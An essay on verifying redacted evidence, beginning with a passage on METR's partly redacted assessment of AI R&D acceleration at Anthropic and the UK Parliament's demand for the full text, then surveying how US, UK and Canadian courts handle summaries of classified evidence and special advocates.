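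"Estimates of algorithmic progress" is a less helpful description than it could be, because a reader who learns only that METR saw such estimates does not know whether they pointed to a speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times. Stating the direction and rough strength of the evidence would be more useful. In the worked example, a range of likelihood ratios for the withheld test was enough to put the reader on the right side of the threshold. Even a rough indication might have been difficult to give here, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would not have produced agreement on a number, but other researchers could have proposed alternatives to METR's interpretation, which is the only one the public has now.

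Readers can still roughly guess how much the hidden evidence mattered. From the published measurements alone, a reader could defend a speed-up of 1.4 about as well as 1.9, and Mowshowitz notes in a heading that the public information could suggest a slower speed-up. He takes METR to be implying that it was free to publish only part of its case and that the unpublished case is stronger. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Since the team began sceptical and ended with an estimate of two, it probably saw strong evidence, although some of what changed its view may have been the benchmark scores that are now public.

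The redactions make it especially hard to judge whether Anthropic's progress will keep accelerating. Benchmark scores show how fast Anthropic has been improving its models, but further acceleration depends on bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, and Anthropic removed the analysis of those. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This is the most alarming claim anyone has drawn from the assessment, and the public has almost no way to test it.

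Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. This left a gap in the evidence that did not come from a redaction, since METR had not yet reached any conclusion to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it.

Because so much depends on METR's judgment, its independence matters more than usual. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions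 could affect its access to companies. That pressure would tend to make it too lenient about redactions, so its complaint that readers must rely on its judgment deserves some extra weight.

### Requests for the full text

Some readers accepted the redactions in exchange for getting the assessment at all. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wrote that he wanted fewer redactions but could accept them "if this is what it takes to get the report". Anthropic was not required to let METR in, and a company that expected to lose control of its data would probably have refused. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help rival developers speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his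 own.

Brinsa was less satisfied with the arrangement. He observed that although METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. He also objected to the delay. The company can already be using a model to help build its successor while outsiders are still discussing the previous model. If new generations come faster, a report that arrives three months late will be more out of date.

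Mowshowitz accepted the redactions but thought Congress should see the full text. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic, and wanted lawmakers to get everything else that the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know and think about the subject. The two positions are consistent because Anthropic's reason for redacting is that other developers would learn from the material, and they would not learn from it if Congress kept it confidential.

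A UK parliamentary committee has pressed the same point. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete assessment by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

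Anthropic declined on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. The only reason she gave for any of the redactions was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

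White also pointed to an essay Amodei had published that week proposing principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A government could enforce such a limit only if it could measure the speed. On present evidence, doing so would require the intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic is withholding, because the published benchmark scores are consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9.

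Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed his request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent disclosure to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. White's letter had not addressed confidential access. A private briefing, with METR's researchers there to interpret the evidence, could address two objections Anthropic might raise: that a committee is more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, and that its members could make little of data that METR's specialists found ambiguous after eleven weeks. As of 5 December, Anthropic had six days left to respond.

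## Summaries in place of classified evidence in US criminal trials

When a US criminal trial involves classified evidence, a judge must approve any summary the government substitutes for it, and can dismiss the charges if the government offers nothing good enough. Congress set up this procedure in the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, and judges have since explained, sometimes line by line, why they accepted some summaries and rejected others. AI developers don't need an outsider's approval for the wording they put in place of redacted passages.

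### The problem and the procedure

Someone on trial for leaking secrets, or for lying about secret work, often knows many other secrets. Before 1980, such a defendant could say that the defence would have to reveal some of them in open court. The government could not tell in advance how much the trial would disclose, and might drop the case rather than take the risk. Lawyers called this tactic graymail, although some defendants really did need the evidence. Prosecutors could not simply withhold it, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Jencks v. United States* (1957) that the government could keep back evidence material to the defence only "at the price of letting the defendant go free".

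According to Walton (2006), in *United States v. Libby*, Congress passed the Act so that the government could learn before a trial how much the trial might damage national security. The Act also let prosecutors ask the judge to accept a substitute for a secret, rather than disclose it or drop the case.

The procedure starts with discovery, when prosecutors hand over the evidence that the defence has a right to see. Under section 4 of the Act, a judge can let the government delete classified items from a document, or replace the document with a summary or a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), the judge must first decide whether the defence would ordinarily have a right to the material, whether the head of the responsible department has personally claimed that it is a state secret, and whether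 it is relevant and helpful to the defence.

The government can argue these points to the judge alone. The judge can then compare the original with the proposed summary, while the defence sees only the summary, even if its lawyers have security clearances. This protects the secret, but the judge has to guess how a defence lawyer would have used the original.

In *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland describes the next steps, which determine what jurors will see. The defendant gives notice, in specific detail, of any classified information he expects to disclose. At a hearing under section 6(a), the judge decides which items are relevant and admissible. The government can then move under section 6(c) to replace an admissible item with a summary or an admission of facts.

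If the judge rejects the replacement, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure by filing an affidavit. Under section 6(e), the judge then dismisses the whole indictment by default. If that would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can instead dismiss particular counts, decide a disputed issue against the government, or strike testimony.

This procedure disadvantages defendants by making them reveal part of their strategy. Ellis (2007) pointed out in *United States v. Rosen* that both sides have to disclose likely witnesses and arguments well before trial, far more than the ordinary rules require.

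### What the defendant must still be able to do

The judge has to accept a replacement if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the classified information would. Congress did not expect an exact equivalent and accepted in its conference report that a defendant might lose some "insignificant tactical advantages". But the Senate committee presumed that no defendant should be worse off because the evidence was classified, and a House committee did not want the right to a fair trial impaired.

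This test is about what the defendant can argue, and a judge can apply it before the trial without predicting the verdict. Ellis reduced it to whether the original contains relevant and significantly exculpatory facts (those tending to show innocence) that the replacement lacks. The defence has to explain why it needs the missing details, and the government then has to persuade the judge that the replacement is fair.

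Judges also have to interpret "substantially". Walton held that the government need not replace every classified item one for one, because courts also limit relevant evidence for other reasons, such as repetition. A judge should ask whether the defendant can still present his defence as a whole, using the replacements and everything else he has.

Walton also held that the importance of the secret "drops out" of the decision once the government has certified that disclosure would do harm. He reasoned that a judge who weighed that importance against the defendant's need would have to second-guess whether the information deserved its classification. A judge therefore can't use the secret's value to justify a weak summary, whereas Anthropic's reviewers have to weigh the company's interests against society's interest in transparency. Unlike Walton, the judge in the Drake case wrote that he had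 repeatedly "weighed the interests of security" against the defendant's need for particular information.

A court can accept a summary that leaves out nearly all the secret detail. Kevin Mallory, a former officer of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, stood trial for conspiring to send defence secrets to China. He planned to argue that he had sent only worthless material, and that if he had wanted to harm the United States, he would have sent the much more valuable secrets he knew. For that argument to work, jurors had to believe that he knew such secrets, but they did not need to learn what the secrets were.

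In a pretrial order, the judge in *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* (2018) ruled that programme names, locations and operational details were irrelevant to Mallory's intent. The two sides then agreed on a summary of his CIA career. It stated that he personally knew highly classified information, including the identities of sensitive human sources, that would be of great value to the Chinese government in particular. Like the substitute for the redacted test in the worked example, the summary gave the direction and rough strength of the evidence without its content. This was enough because Mallory's argument depended on how valuable the secrets were.

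### Missing context and unknown reliability: the Moussaoui case

Zacarias Moussaoui, an admitted member of al Qaeda, faced the death penalty for conspiring in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Federal agents had arrested him about a month before the attacks, and he claimed that al Qaeda had meant him for a later operation. The United States was holding three al Qaeda members abroad who might have supported this claim. The trial judge ordered the government to let the defence question them by video. The government refused because interrupting their interrogation could mean losing information about future attacks. It offered written statements in place of their testimony.

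The trial judge rejected the statements. The government did not oppose dismissal as a remedy, which it saw as the quickest route to an appeal, but she instead ruled out the death penalty and barred prosecutors from arguing that Moussaoui had any part in the attacks or knew of them.

Three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, heard the appeal. Wilkins, Williams and Gregory (2004) published a first opinion in *United States of America v. Zacarias Moussaoui* in April and an amended one in September. They held that the Act did not strictly cover access to witnesses, but they used its test. They also agreed that the government's statements were inadequate as written.

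Each statement was three steps away from the witness. Interrogators wrote reports for the military and intelligence agencies. Officials then put excerpts about Moussaoui and the attacks into summaries for the court case, and the government wrote its proposed statements from those summaries. The table shows what the judges found at each step.

| Step | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Interrogations to reports | Interrogators recorded only what had intelligence value, and the trial judge thought the reports unreliable |
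| Reports to summaries | Accurate, in the trial judge's view |
| Summaries to proposed statements | Left out information that helped Moussaoui, added at least one incriminating inference that the witness had not supplied, and did not show that the answers came from several months of questioning |

The faults in the last step were the easiest to repair because the judges and defence lawyers could compare the summaries with the statements. The appeals court majority therefore kept the summaries but changed who would select from them.

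Under the new procedure, Moussaoui's lawyers would choose the passages they wanted jurors to read. The trial judge would compile them, keeping the exact wording of the summaries as far as possible, but could change the names of people or places for security. Only Moussaoui could put the compilation in evidence, and he could choose not to. The defence would no longer depend on the prosecution to notice which passages were helpful, and nobody could add an inference by paraphrasing.

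Selective quotation can also mislead, so the government could ask for additions that readers would need to understand the passages Moussaoui chose. In the amended opinion, Wilkins, Williams and Gregory (2004) gave two examples, with the text of both blacked out. In one, Moussaoui quotes one sentence from a witness and the government wants to add the next. It can't, because the next sentence is only the witness's speculation and does not clarify the first. In the other, Moussaoui's extract makes a witness sound more senior in al Qaeda than he was. If the witness's rank matters to the case, the government can insist on adding the missing phrases. It cannot add evidence that merely makes Moussaoui look guilty.

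In April the appeals court also wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that the passages were what the witnesses would say if they testified, that the conditions of questioning gave some guarantee of reliability, and that nobody involved in the case had had any input into the process.

The last of these was wrong. Twenty days after the April opinion, the government wrote to the court to "clarify certain factual matters". Members of the prosecution team had provided information that fed into the questioning. The appeals court decided that this had not been unfair to Moussaoui, but told the trial judge to reflect it in the instructions and to let Moussaoui submit his own questions. The judges had approved a false description of the evidence despite having access to the classified record, because on this point they knew only what the government had told them.

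The three judges disagreed about whether any instruction could make up for what was missing. Gregory, who dissented on the new procedure, wanted jurors to have the full summaries, subject to ordinary objections. He also pointed out that the summaries were not answers to the questions Moussaoui would have asked. The most important question for a death sentence was whether Moussaoui had taken part in the attacks or known about them in advance. If the interrogators never asked it, the summaries would contain no answer, and prosecutors could tell jurors that nobody but Moussaoui had denied his involvement.

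Omissions can occur before anyone writes a summary. Interrogators wanted to prevent attacks and had no duty to record evidence that helped a defendant. The majority in Moussaoui's case conceded that a witness might have said something significant in his favour that never reached the reports, though it thought this unlikely. Comparing the summaries with the reports could not reveal such an omission.

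On reliability, the majority reasoned that interrogators had a strong interest in getting the truth, since other people would act on their reports. But it barred the trial judge from telling jurors that the statements were true. Mariner (2004), in *What the Asterisks Can't Hide*, argued the opposite about reliability, citing newspaper reports that interrogators had deprived detainees of sleep and bound them in painful positions, which would make their answers suspect. The word "interrogation" was blacked out of the April opinion, but she showed that any reader could infer it from the surrounding sentences.

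Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a witness speaking freely would have a 90% chance of saying that Moussaoui was not involved if that were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the interrogation made the witness's answers worthless, in which case he would have a 50% chance of making the statement whether or not it was true. The overall probabilities become 70% and 30%, and the ratio falls to about 2.3. A juror who reads the statement without knowing how interrogators obtained it cannot tell which ratio to use.

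Mariner also doubted that the threat of dismissal would make the government offer better statements. If the federal case collapsed, the government could try Moussaoui before a military commission, which it might even prefer. The appeals court also removed the trial judge's sanctions, reasoning that adequate substitutes were possible. Gregory would have kept the bar on a death sentence, which he saw as protecting the defendant rather than punishing the government. Moussaoui eventually pleaded guilty to six conspiracy counts. Traxler, a later chief judge of the same court, recounted that a jury declined to impose the death penalty and Moussaoui received a life sentence.

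### Lost detail and slanted wording: Fernandez and Sedaghaty

Mallory's summary worked because his defence did not depend on what the secrets were, unlike the defence in *United States v. Fernandez* (1990), an earlier Fourth Circuit case. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of lying to investigators about the supply of arms to Nicaraguan rebels. He wanted to use classified details of the agency's stations and projects in the region, but the government offered jurors a much more general account.

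The trial judge found the substitutes inadequate and dismissed the case when the attorney general refused to allow disclosure. The appeals court upheld his decision, holding that the substitutes "fell far short of informing the jury" about what the judge had found essential to the defence. Wilkins and colleagues later quoted this passage. A true statement can still fail in this way, because a juror who learns only that an officer worked on several projects can't tell whether he lied about one of them.

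In *Sedaghaty*, the appeals court found that the trial judge should not have accepted an unclassified summary of classified information. Pirouz Sedaghaty, also known as Pete Seda, helped run the US branch of Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity. The government charged him with falsifying the charity's tax return to hide money meant for fighters in Chechnya. Before trial, it acknowledged that it had classified information that would help his defence, and the judge approved the summary of it.

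The summary began with a man who had worked for Al-Haramain in 2000 and 2001. According to information the government had obtained, he was responsible for passing the charity's money, including money from its US branch, to another man's representative "to be smuggled into Chechnya". This was a strange opening for a summary of evidence meant to help Seda. In *United States v. Sedaghaty*, a case brief for law students, Munson notes that the summary included both incriminating and helpful information but was worded to emphasise the incriminating part. The word "smuggled" itself suggests guilt in a way that "taken" would not.

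In *United States v. Sedaghaty*, the Ninth Circuit held that the summary of classified evidence was inadequate because it was both slanted and incomplete. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), the government must provide "an adequate and neutral summary" of any information relevant to the defence. Rewording would have fixed the slant but not the missing facts. The trial judge had approved the summary after reviewing classified material in private, so access to the original does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice a summary's flaws. The defence lawyers had the best reason to look for slant, but they could not compare the summary with the original.

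Seda's case also shows that a summary can omit useful information even when there is no secret to protect. An FBI agent interviewed Richard Cabral, whose wife Barbara was an important prosecution witness. One draft of the interview summary recorded that he did not recall Seda discussing Kosovo or support for fighters there, but another draft left this out. Prosecutors had not given the defence these drafts, the records of FBI payments, or notes showing that an agent had told Barbara Cabral the FBI might help her with money after the trial.

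The Ninth Circuit found that this evidence alone justified a new trial. It used a different test from the one for classified substitutes, because the evidence was not classified and the government should have handed it over. Under this test, a court considers all the withheld items together and asks whether there is a reasonable probability that disclosing them would have changed the verdict. This is closer to asking whether a redaction changes a reader's conclusion. The test for classified substitutes is stricter in one respect, since a substitute can fail because it takes away one of the defendant's arguments, even if that argument might not have won.

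### Judging a summary line by line: the Libby case

Lewis Libby had been national security adviser to the US vice president. Prosecutors accused him of lying to the FBI and a grand jury about his conversations with reporters concerning Valerie Wilson, who worked for the CIA. He argued that he had misremembered the conversations because he was so busy and some of the matters he dealt with were so grave. To support this defence, he wanted to use 66 documents and 18 pages of summaries on nine topics.

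Walton saw that the two parts of the defence needed different amounts of detail. Libby could use calendars and a count of briefings to show how busy he was, but he had to tell jurors something about a particular threat to show why it would have made him forget other things.

The government proposed a long statement admitting that Libby had worked long hours on extremely important matters, such as terrorist threats and the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. It also proposed a replacement for each topic summary and document. In November 2006, Walton and the lawyers went through these proposals document by document. They settled most of the disputes by changing the wording, and the government revised one document five times. The government had reason to keep revising because it could lose the case if it refused.

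Some disputes remained, and the table gives three of them. In each, Walton admitted that the replacement took something away from Libby.

| What the replacement lost | Why Walton accepted it |
|---|---|
| A link between a threat and something Libby had learned earlier | The substance of the threat remained, and the date was not among the most important in the case |
| One fact from Libby's notes of a meeting on 11 June 2003 | It was secondary to the plan he was advocating, and his calendar showed 15 meetings that day |
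| That a briefing on 10 July 2003 had added to an existing concern | The date was critical, but Libby could tell essentially the same story from a longer summary of the topic |

Walton's reasoning is sensible if the remaining evidence supports the same point. Jurors would hear about 15 terrorist threats from a single week, and one vague detail about a sixteenth would hardly change their picture of Libby's state of mind. If Libby had relied on one threat alone, the same vagueness could have ruined his defence. The method is weak because a judge can excuse each loss of detail by pointing to the other evidence, some of which has lost detail too. Walton guarded against this by also judging all the replacements together.

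The public can follow Walton's method but can't check his comparisons, because the government redacted his opinion before publication. At one point he called the difference between the government's wording and Libby's "inappreciable", but both versions are redacted. Libby's lawyers had seen both and could object, as they did to several of the replacements.

Ellis did a similar exercise in *Rosen*, over 11 days of hearings. The defendants, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, had worked for a pro-Israel lobbying group, and the government accused them of conspiring to obtain and pass on defence secrets. Ellis thought each ruling required a clear understanding of how the classified detail related to the charges and the defence, and some experience of how jurors respond to evidence. The judge therefore has to make an educated guess about how jurors will respond to a substitute before any of them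 has read it.

### Code words for the public and full text for the jury

Under the Act, jurors and the public get the same substitute. In *Rosen*, the government also wanted to use the silent witness rule, which judges had developed outside the Act. Under this rule, jurors, lawyers and the judge see the secret text, while the public hears only code words for it. A witness might refer to "Country A" or to a line on a certain page, and the jurors look up the meaning in a key or in their own copies. When a recording reaches a secret passage, the public hears static while the jurors listen to the original through headphones.

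This solves the problem that made the substitutes fail in *Fernandez*, because jurors lose none of the detail. The Fourth Circuit called the idea "ingenious" in that case but rejected it because the government proposed it too late.

The main objection is that the technique closes part of the trial. The US Constitution guarantees the accused a public trial, so that other people can see whether the court is treating them fairly. People who hear only code words may be unable to tell whether a witness's answer was convincing. Ellis agreed that this was a partial closure and that the Act did not authorise it, though he found that the Act did not forbid it either. He would allow it only if the government proved four things:

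- it had an overriding reason to close that part of the trial;
- the closure was no broader than necessary;
- no reasonable alternative existed, including an ordinary summary;
- the defendants kept substantially the same ability to make their defence as they would have with full public disclosure.

The last condition matters because code words can hurt a defendant even when jurors have the full text. Lawyers may find it hard to question a witness about facts that nobody can say aloud, and jurors may get confused. The procedure also suggests to jurors that the information is a closely guarded secret. In *Rosen*, the jury had to decide whether the defendants had conspired to disclose such secrets.

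The codes may not even protect the secret. Ellis noted that a witness who had to say "Country A" might also have to describe his job in open court. If he worked on one particular country, anyone listening could guess which country "Country A" was.

In its first motion, the government asked to use the rule for 36 documents and more than 18 minutes of recordings. Ellis rejected the motion because so much secrecy would in effect have closed the trial. The government then asked to use it for one document and less than seven minutes of recordings. He eventually approved 4 minutes and 6 seconds out of more than four hours of recordings, or about 1.6%. Much of what the government first asked to keep from the public apparently did not require the rule.

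The judge in Mallory's trial extended the silent witness rule to public documents. Mallory wanted to show that the information he had sent to China was already widely known, so his lawyer planned to have a government expert read from documents that anyone could find on the internet. The government objected that reporters in the courtroom would match these documents with the earlier testimony and work out what the classified ones contained. The judge agreed and applied the rule to 17 public documents. According to Niemeyer (2022), in *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory*, this affected perhaps half an hour of a nine-day trial.

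Mallory appealed, arguing that the judge had denied him a public trial. The Fourth Circuit had never decided the question before. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mallory* (2022) reports that the court held that even if the procedure partially closed the trial, a substantial reason justified it. The government reasonably worried about matching, since a harmless document can reveal a secret once someone shows what it corresponds to. But Mallory argued that the supposed secrets were already public, and the jurors could compare the two sets of documents while people in the public seats could not.

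## Lawyers who see secret evidence on another person's behalf

A judge who approves a summary of secret evidence has to guess how the affected person's lawyers would have used the original. Courts can reduce the guesswork by letting a lawyer read the original on that person's behalf. In the United States, the defendant's own lawyer does this. The UK and Canada appoint a separate lawyer, called a special advocate, who needs permission to discuss the case with the person after reading the secret material. Judges in Europe, the UK and Canada have since concluded that even an excellent special advocate can do little for someone who does not know the allegations.

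### Cleared defence counsel in the United States

A defendant in a US criminal trial chooses a lawyer, or the court appoints one, and the government decides whether to give that lawyer a security clearance. The judge then issues a protective order governing how the defence handles classified material and what the lawyer may pass on. In the prosecution of the lobbyists Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, the defence lawyers had clearances and the defendants did not, as Ellis noted.

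Cleared lawyers read the classified evidence that prosecutors hand over in discovery, but not material the judge has let the government delete or summarise. Ellis issued a sealed order restricting discovery early in the case.

Lawyers who have read the secret evidence still represent the defendant. They can meet the defendant, take instructions and plan the defence, provided they do not reveal secrets the defendant may not see. For example, a lawyer can ask where the defendant was in a certain month and compare the answer with the file. The question itself might reveal something secret, so the government has to rely on the lawyer's discretion.

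Rosen and Weissman's lawyers gave notice of a great deal of material they wanted jurors to hear, partly because they could not know which items the government would call classified. They then contested the government's proposed replacements for about 38 government documents, 8 public documents and 22 recordings. Because they had read the originals, they could point to what each replacement left out, which Pete Seda's lawyers could not do with the slanted summary in his case.

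### Special advocates in the UK

In a closed material procedure, a UK court considers evidence that one party may not see. Parliament extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims in 2013. Before that, a court that agreed to protect a secret had to exclude it from the case. Ministers said this forced them to settle claims they might have been able to defend, according to the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley. Exclusion could also hurt claimants, because it would remove evidence of disgraceful behaviour by an intelligence agency.

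The Attorney General appoints the special advocate. Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office* that some early detainees refused to deal with special advocates because the law officers who appointed them also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the person whose interests the advocate represents has almost always chosen the advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. But the advocate takes no instructions from that person and is not responsible to them as a lawyer is to a client.

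Before the appointment, the government checks whether the advocate learned anything in earlier secret cases that might slip out in conversation with the person. The advocate can then talk freely with the person and their ordinary lawyers until the government serves the closed material, but during that time neither the advocate nor the person knows what the secret evidence is about. Afterwards the person can still send information to the advocate, but the advocate needs permission to reply.

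In the closed hearing, the advocate reads the secret evidence the government relies on, cross-examines its witnesses and argues that the government should disclose more. If the judge decides that fairness requires more disclosure, the government can release the material or stop relying on it. If its case cannot stand without that material, the government loses. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (Phillips, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2009) quotes Lady Hale's observation that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought. Prosecutors in the Libby case, who revised one document five times, seem to have found the same.

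### Special advocates in Canada

Canadian ministers can sign a security certificate declaring that a non-citizen is too dangerous to stay in the country. A Federal Court judge then decides whether the certificate is reasonable, partly on evidence that the person is not allowed to see.

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights praised a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer, instructed by the court, cross-examined witnesses while the person whose case it was stayed out of the room. The UK modelled its special advocates on that description. But by 2007 no such lawyer took part in Canada's security certificate cases, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the procedure for those cases in *Charkaoui* because nobody who had seen the secret evidence was there to challenge it for the person named in the certificate. Canada's Parliament added special advocates the following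 year.

The judge appoints the advocate from a list the justice minister keeps, and gives particular weight to the named person's preference. The advocate receives the secret information the ministers have given the judge. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone. In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to grant this permission liberally, and to refuse it only if the government shows a real risk of harmful disclosure.

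The advocate can cross-examine witnesses, challenge the reliability of the evidence, and dispute the government's claim that disclosure would endanger national security. Canadian law also requires the judge to give the person summaries throughout the case that keep them reasonably informed about it.

### The minimum that the person must know

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of eleven people the UK had detained as suspected international terrorists. It accepted that special advocates could test secret evidence and argue for more disclosure. But it held that they could not do so "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions.

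The court gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer with an alibi, or an innocent reason for being there, without knowing who had informed on him. If the government told him only that he had links to terrorism, he could do little except deny it. The court therefore held that a hearing is unfair if the case disclosed to the person consists purely of general assertions and the decision rests solely or decisively on secret evidence.

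Four months later, nine judges of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this to three men under control orders. These orders could severely restrict a suspect's movements, sometimes almost to the point of house arrest, and the government needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to impose one. The table shows what each man knew and what the judge who had seen the secret evidence concluded.

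| Man | What the government told him | What the trial judge concluded |
|---|---|---|
| AF | He had links with Islamist extremists, some of them in a banned organisation | His special advocates' efforts had been ineffective without his instructions |
| AN | He was connected with extremists and involved in planning attacks and helping others take part in terrorism abroad | He did not know a substantial part of the case and could not answer it himself |
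| AE | He had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities | The process had been fair, largely because of the special advocate |

Phillips and colleagues held that none of the three had received enough information. A person under a control order must receive the gist, an outline of the allegations specific enough to let them instruct the special advocate, but need not receive the evidence or its sources. Lord Hope added that the person must sometimes answer detail with detail, so a gist that is adequate for one allegation may be too vague for another.

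The rule applies however strong the secret evidence is. Earlier judgments had left open whether a judge could withhold the gist when disclosing it would not change the result. Lord Justice Sedley had rejected that idea in the Court of Appeal, because it is "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

Lord Phillips thought that able judges and advocates could have applied the exception without much risk of injustice, given how little evidence it takes to justify suspicion. He supported the rule anyway, for three reasons. In many cases a judge cannot be confident that disclosure would make no difference. People resent a decision that they had no chance to influence. And the public should be able to see that a court is doing justice, rather than take it on trust.

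Lord Hoffmann agreed to the result only because European law bound the UK, and he thought the European court was wrong. He argued that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that no procedure can remove every risk of error. He did not think a small chance that a suspect might have an answer justified giving up orders against dangerous people. His objection is strongest if the only purpose of disclosure is to reach the right decision. It does not address Lord Phillips's concern about public confidence, although Lord Hoffmann accepted that some people would feel a sense of injustice.

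Canada's Supreme Court set a similar rule in *Harkat*. Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee, was fighting a certificate that accused him of links to terrorism. The court held that a person named in such a certificate must always receive enough disclosure to instruct their own lawyer and to give the special advocates useful information. A judge cannot go below this minimum to protect national security. If the ministers cannot safely disclose that much, they must withdraw the evidence, even if that ends the case.

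*Harkat* also shows that a special advocate may have only a summary to work from. The intelligence service had destroyed its original records of intercepted conversations and kept only summaries. The court found that the service should have kept the originals, but admitted the summaries because it thought the loss had not seriously harmed Harkat's ability to answer the case. Neither he nor his special advocates could check the summaries against the originals.

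### Where the minimum does not apply

In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer was not entitled to a gist of the secret evidence. The Home Office had suspended Kashif Tariq and withdrawn his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed discrimination. Most of the judges thought the special advocate and the tribunal's scrutiny protected him enough, because he was seeking damages and his liberty was not at stake. Lord Kerr dissented.

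UK judges decide whether someone gets a gist mainly by which right is at stake. Tan (2026), in *Policing Disclosure*, places detention and asset freezing at one end of the range and employment vetting at the other. In January 2026 the High Court refused a gist to a British woman in a Syrian camp who was challenging the Foreign Secretary's refusal of consular help. The court held that the right to a fair hearing did not cover such claims (Administrative Court Blog, *Hard core public authority prerogatives and disclosure in national security cases*, 2026).

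Another case that year raised the question of whether a person could be told something less than a gist. Fahad Ansari is a solicitor who represents Hamas in its attempt to overturn its UK ban. In August 2025 police stopped him as he returned from a family holiday in Ireland and copied the contents of his phone. He challenged the seizure and asked for a gist of the secret reasons for it. Chamberlain, who also decided the *Al-Libi* case, held that Ansari was not entitled to one, because the police had made no formal allegation that he had to answer and he would have full procedural rights if they later prosecuted him.

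Some earlier judgments had suggested that a person in Ansari's position might get a less detailed gist. Tan reports that Chamberlain rejected this because anything less than the minimum would, by definition, not let Ansari mount an effective challenge, but would still do some damage to national security. This argument works if a gist's only purpose is to let someone answer the whole case. A less detailed gist could still let a person correct one mistake, or help an outsider estimate how serious the matter was. The Court of Appeal paused Ansari's case in May 2026 to consider what the police must disclose.

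### What special advocates complain about

In a 2012 article, before the 2013 Act came into force, Chamberlain compared closed material procedures to the secret trial in Kafka's novel. The Society of Conservative Lawyers, which mentions the article, distinguishes the unfairness built into the procedure from the further unfairness of failing to support special advocates. The built-in unfairness is harder to fix, and the limit on communication is its clearest example.

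Under the rules, an advocate needs the court's permission to ask the person a question. Since 2016 an informal arrangement has let the advocate ask the government's lawyers first and skip the court if they agree. Ouseley recommended adding this arrangement to the rules, along with a confidential channel between the advocate and the person's side. The UK government accepted both recommendations in *Closed material procedure* (2024). These changes should save time, but the government still checks messages for security, so the advocate cannot freely ask about the secret allegations.

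One alternative would be a confidentiality ring, in which a few named people read sensitive material and promise not to pass it on. This would resemble the American arrangement. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* reports that a High Court judge refused a ring to a former senior officer whom the inquiry had excluded from its most secret hearings.

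Advocates also have little chance of getting secret material released. In the control order cases, they told the House of Lords which principles judges applied to such requests:

- the judge did not weigh harm to justice against harm to national security;
- it made no difference that a document might help the suspect;
- the judge had to treat disclosure to the suspect as disclosure to the whole world;
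- confirming a suspicion counted as harm, even if the suspect already believed, for example, that someone was tapping his phone;
- only very convincing material could overcome the Security Service's view of the risk.

Judges upheld the vast majority of the government's objections. Lady Hale replied that the gist rule would provide the missing protection, since the government would lose any case in which it withheld too much for a fair hearing. But the rule helps only people who are entitled to a gist, and someone like Tariq must rely on the ordinary disclosure process, where the advocates usually lose.

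Special advocates have also long complained that they have no practical way to call their own evidence and that they receive secret material late. Ouseley found a version of this delay in Northern Ireland, where civil courts do not generally require witness statements before a hearing. He wanted the advocates there to receive secret statements well in advance, so that they could seek further disclosure and take instructions on anything released. The UK government refused, saying that secret witnesses were too rare to justify changing the rules.

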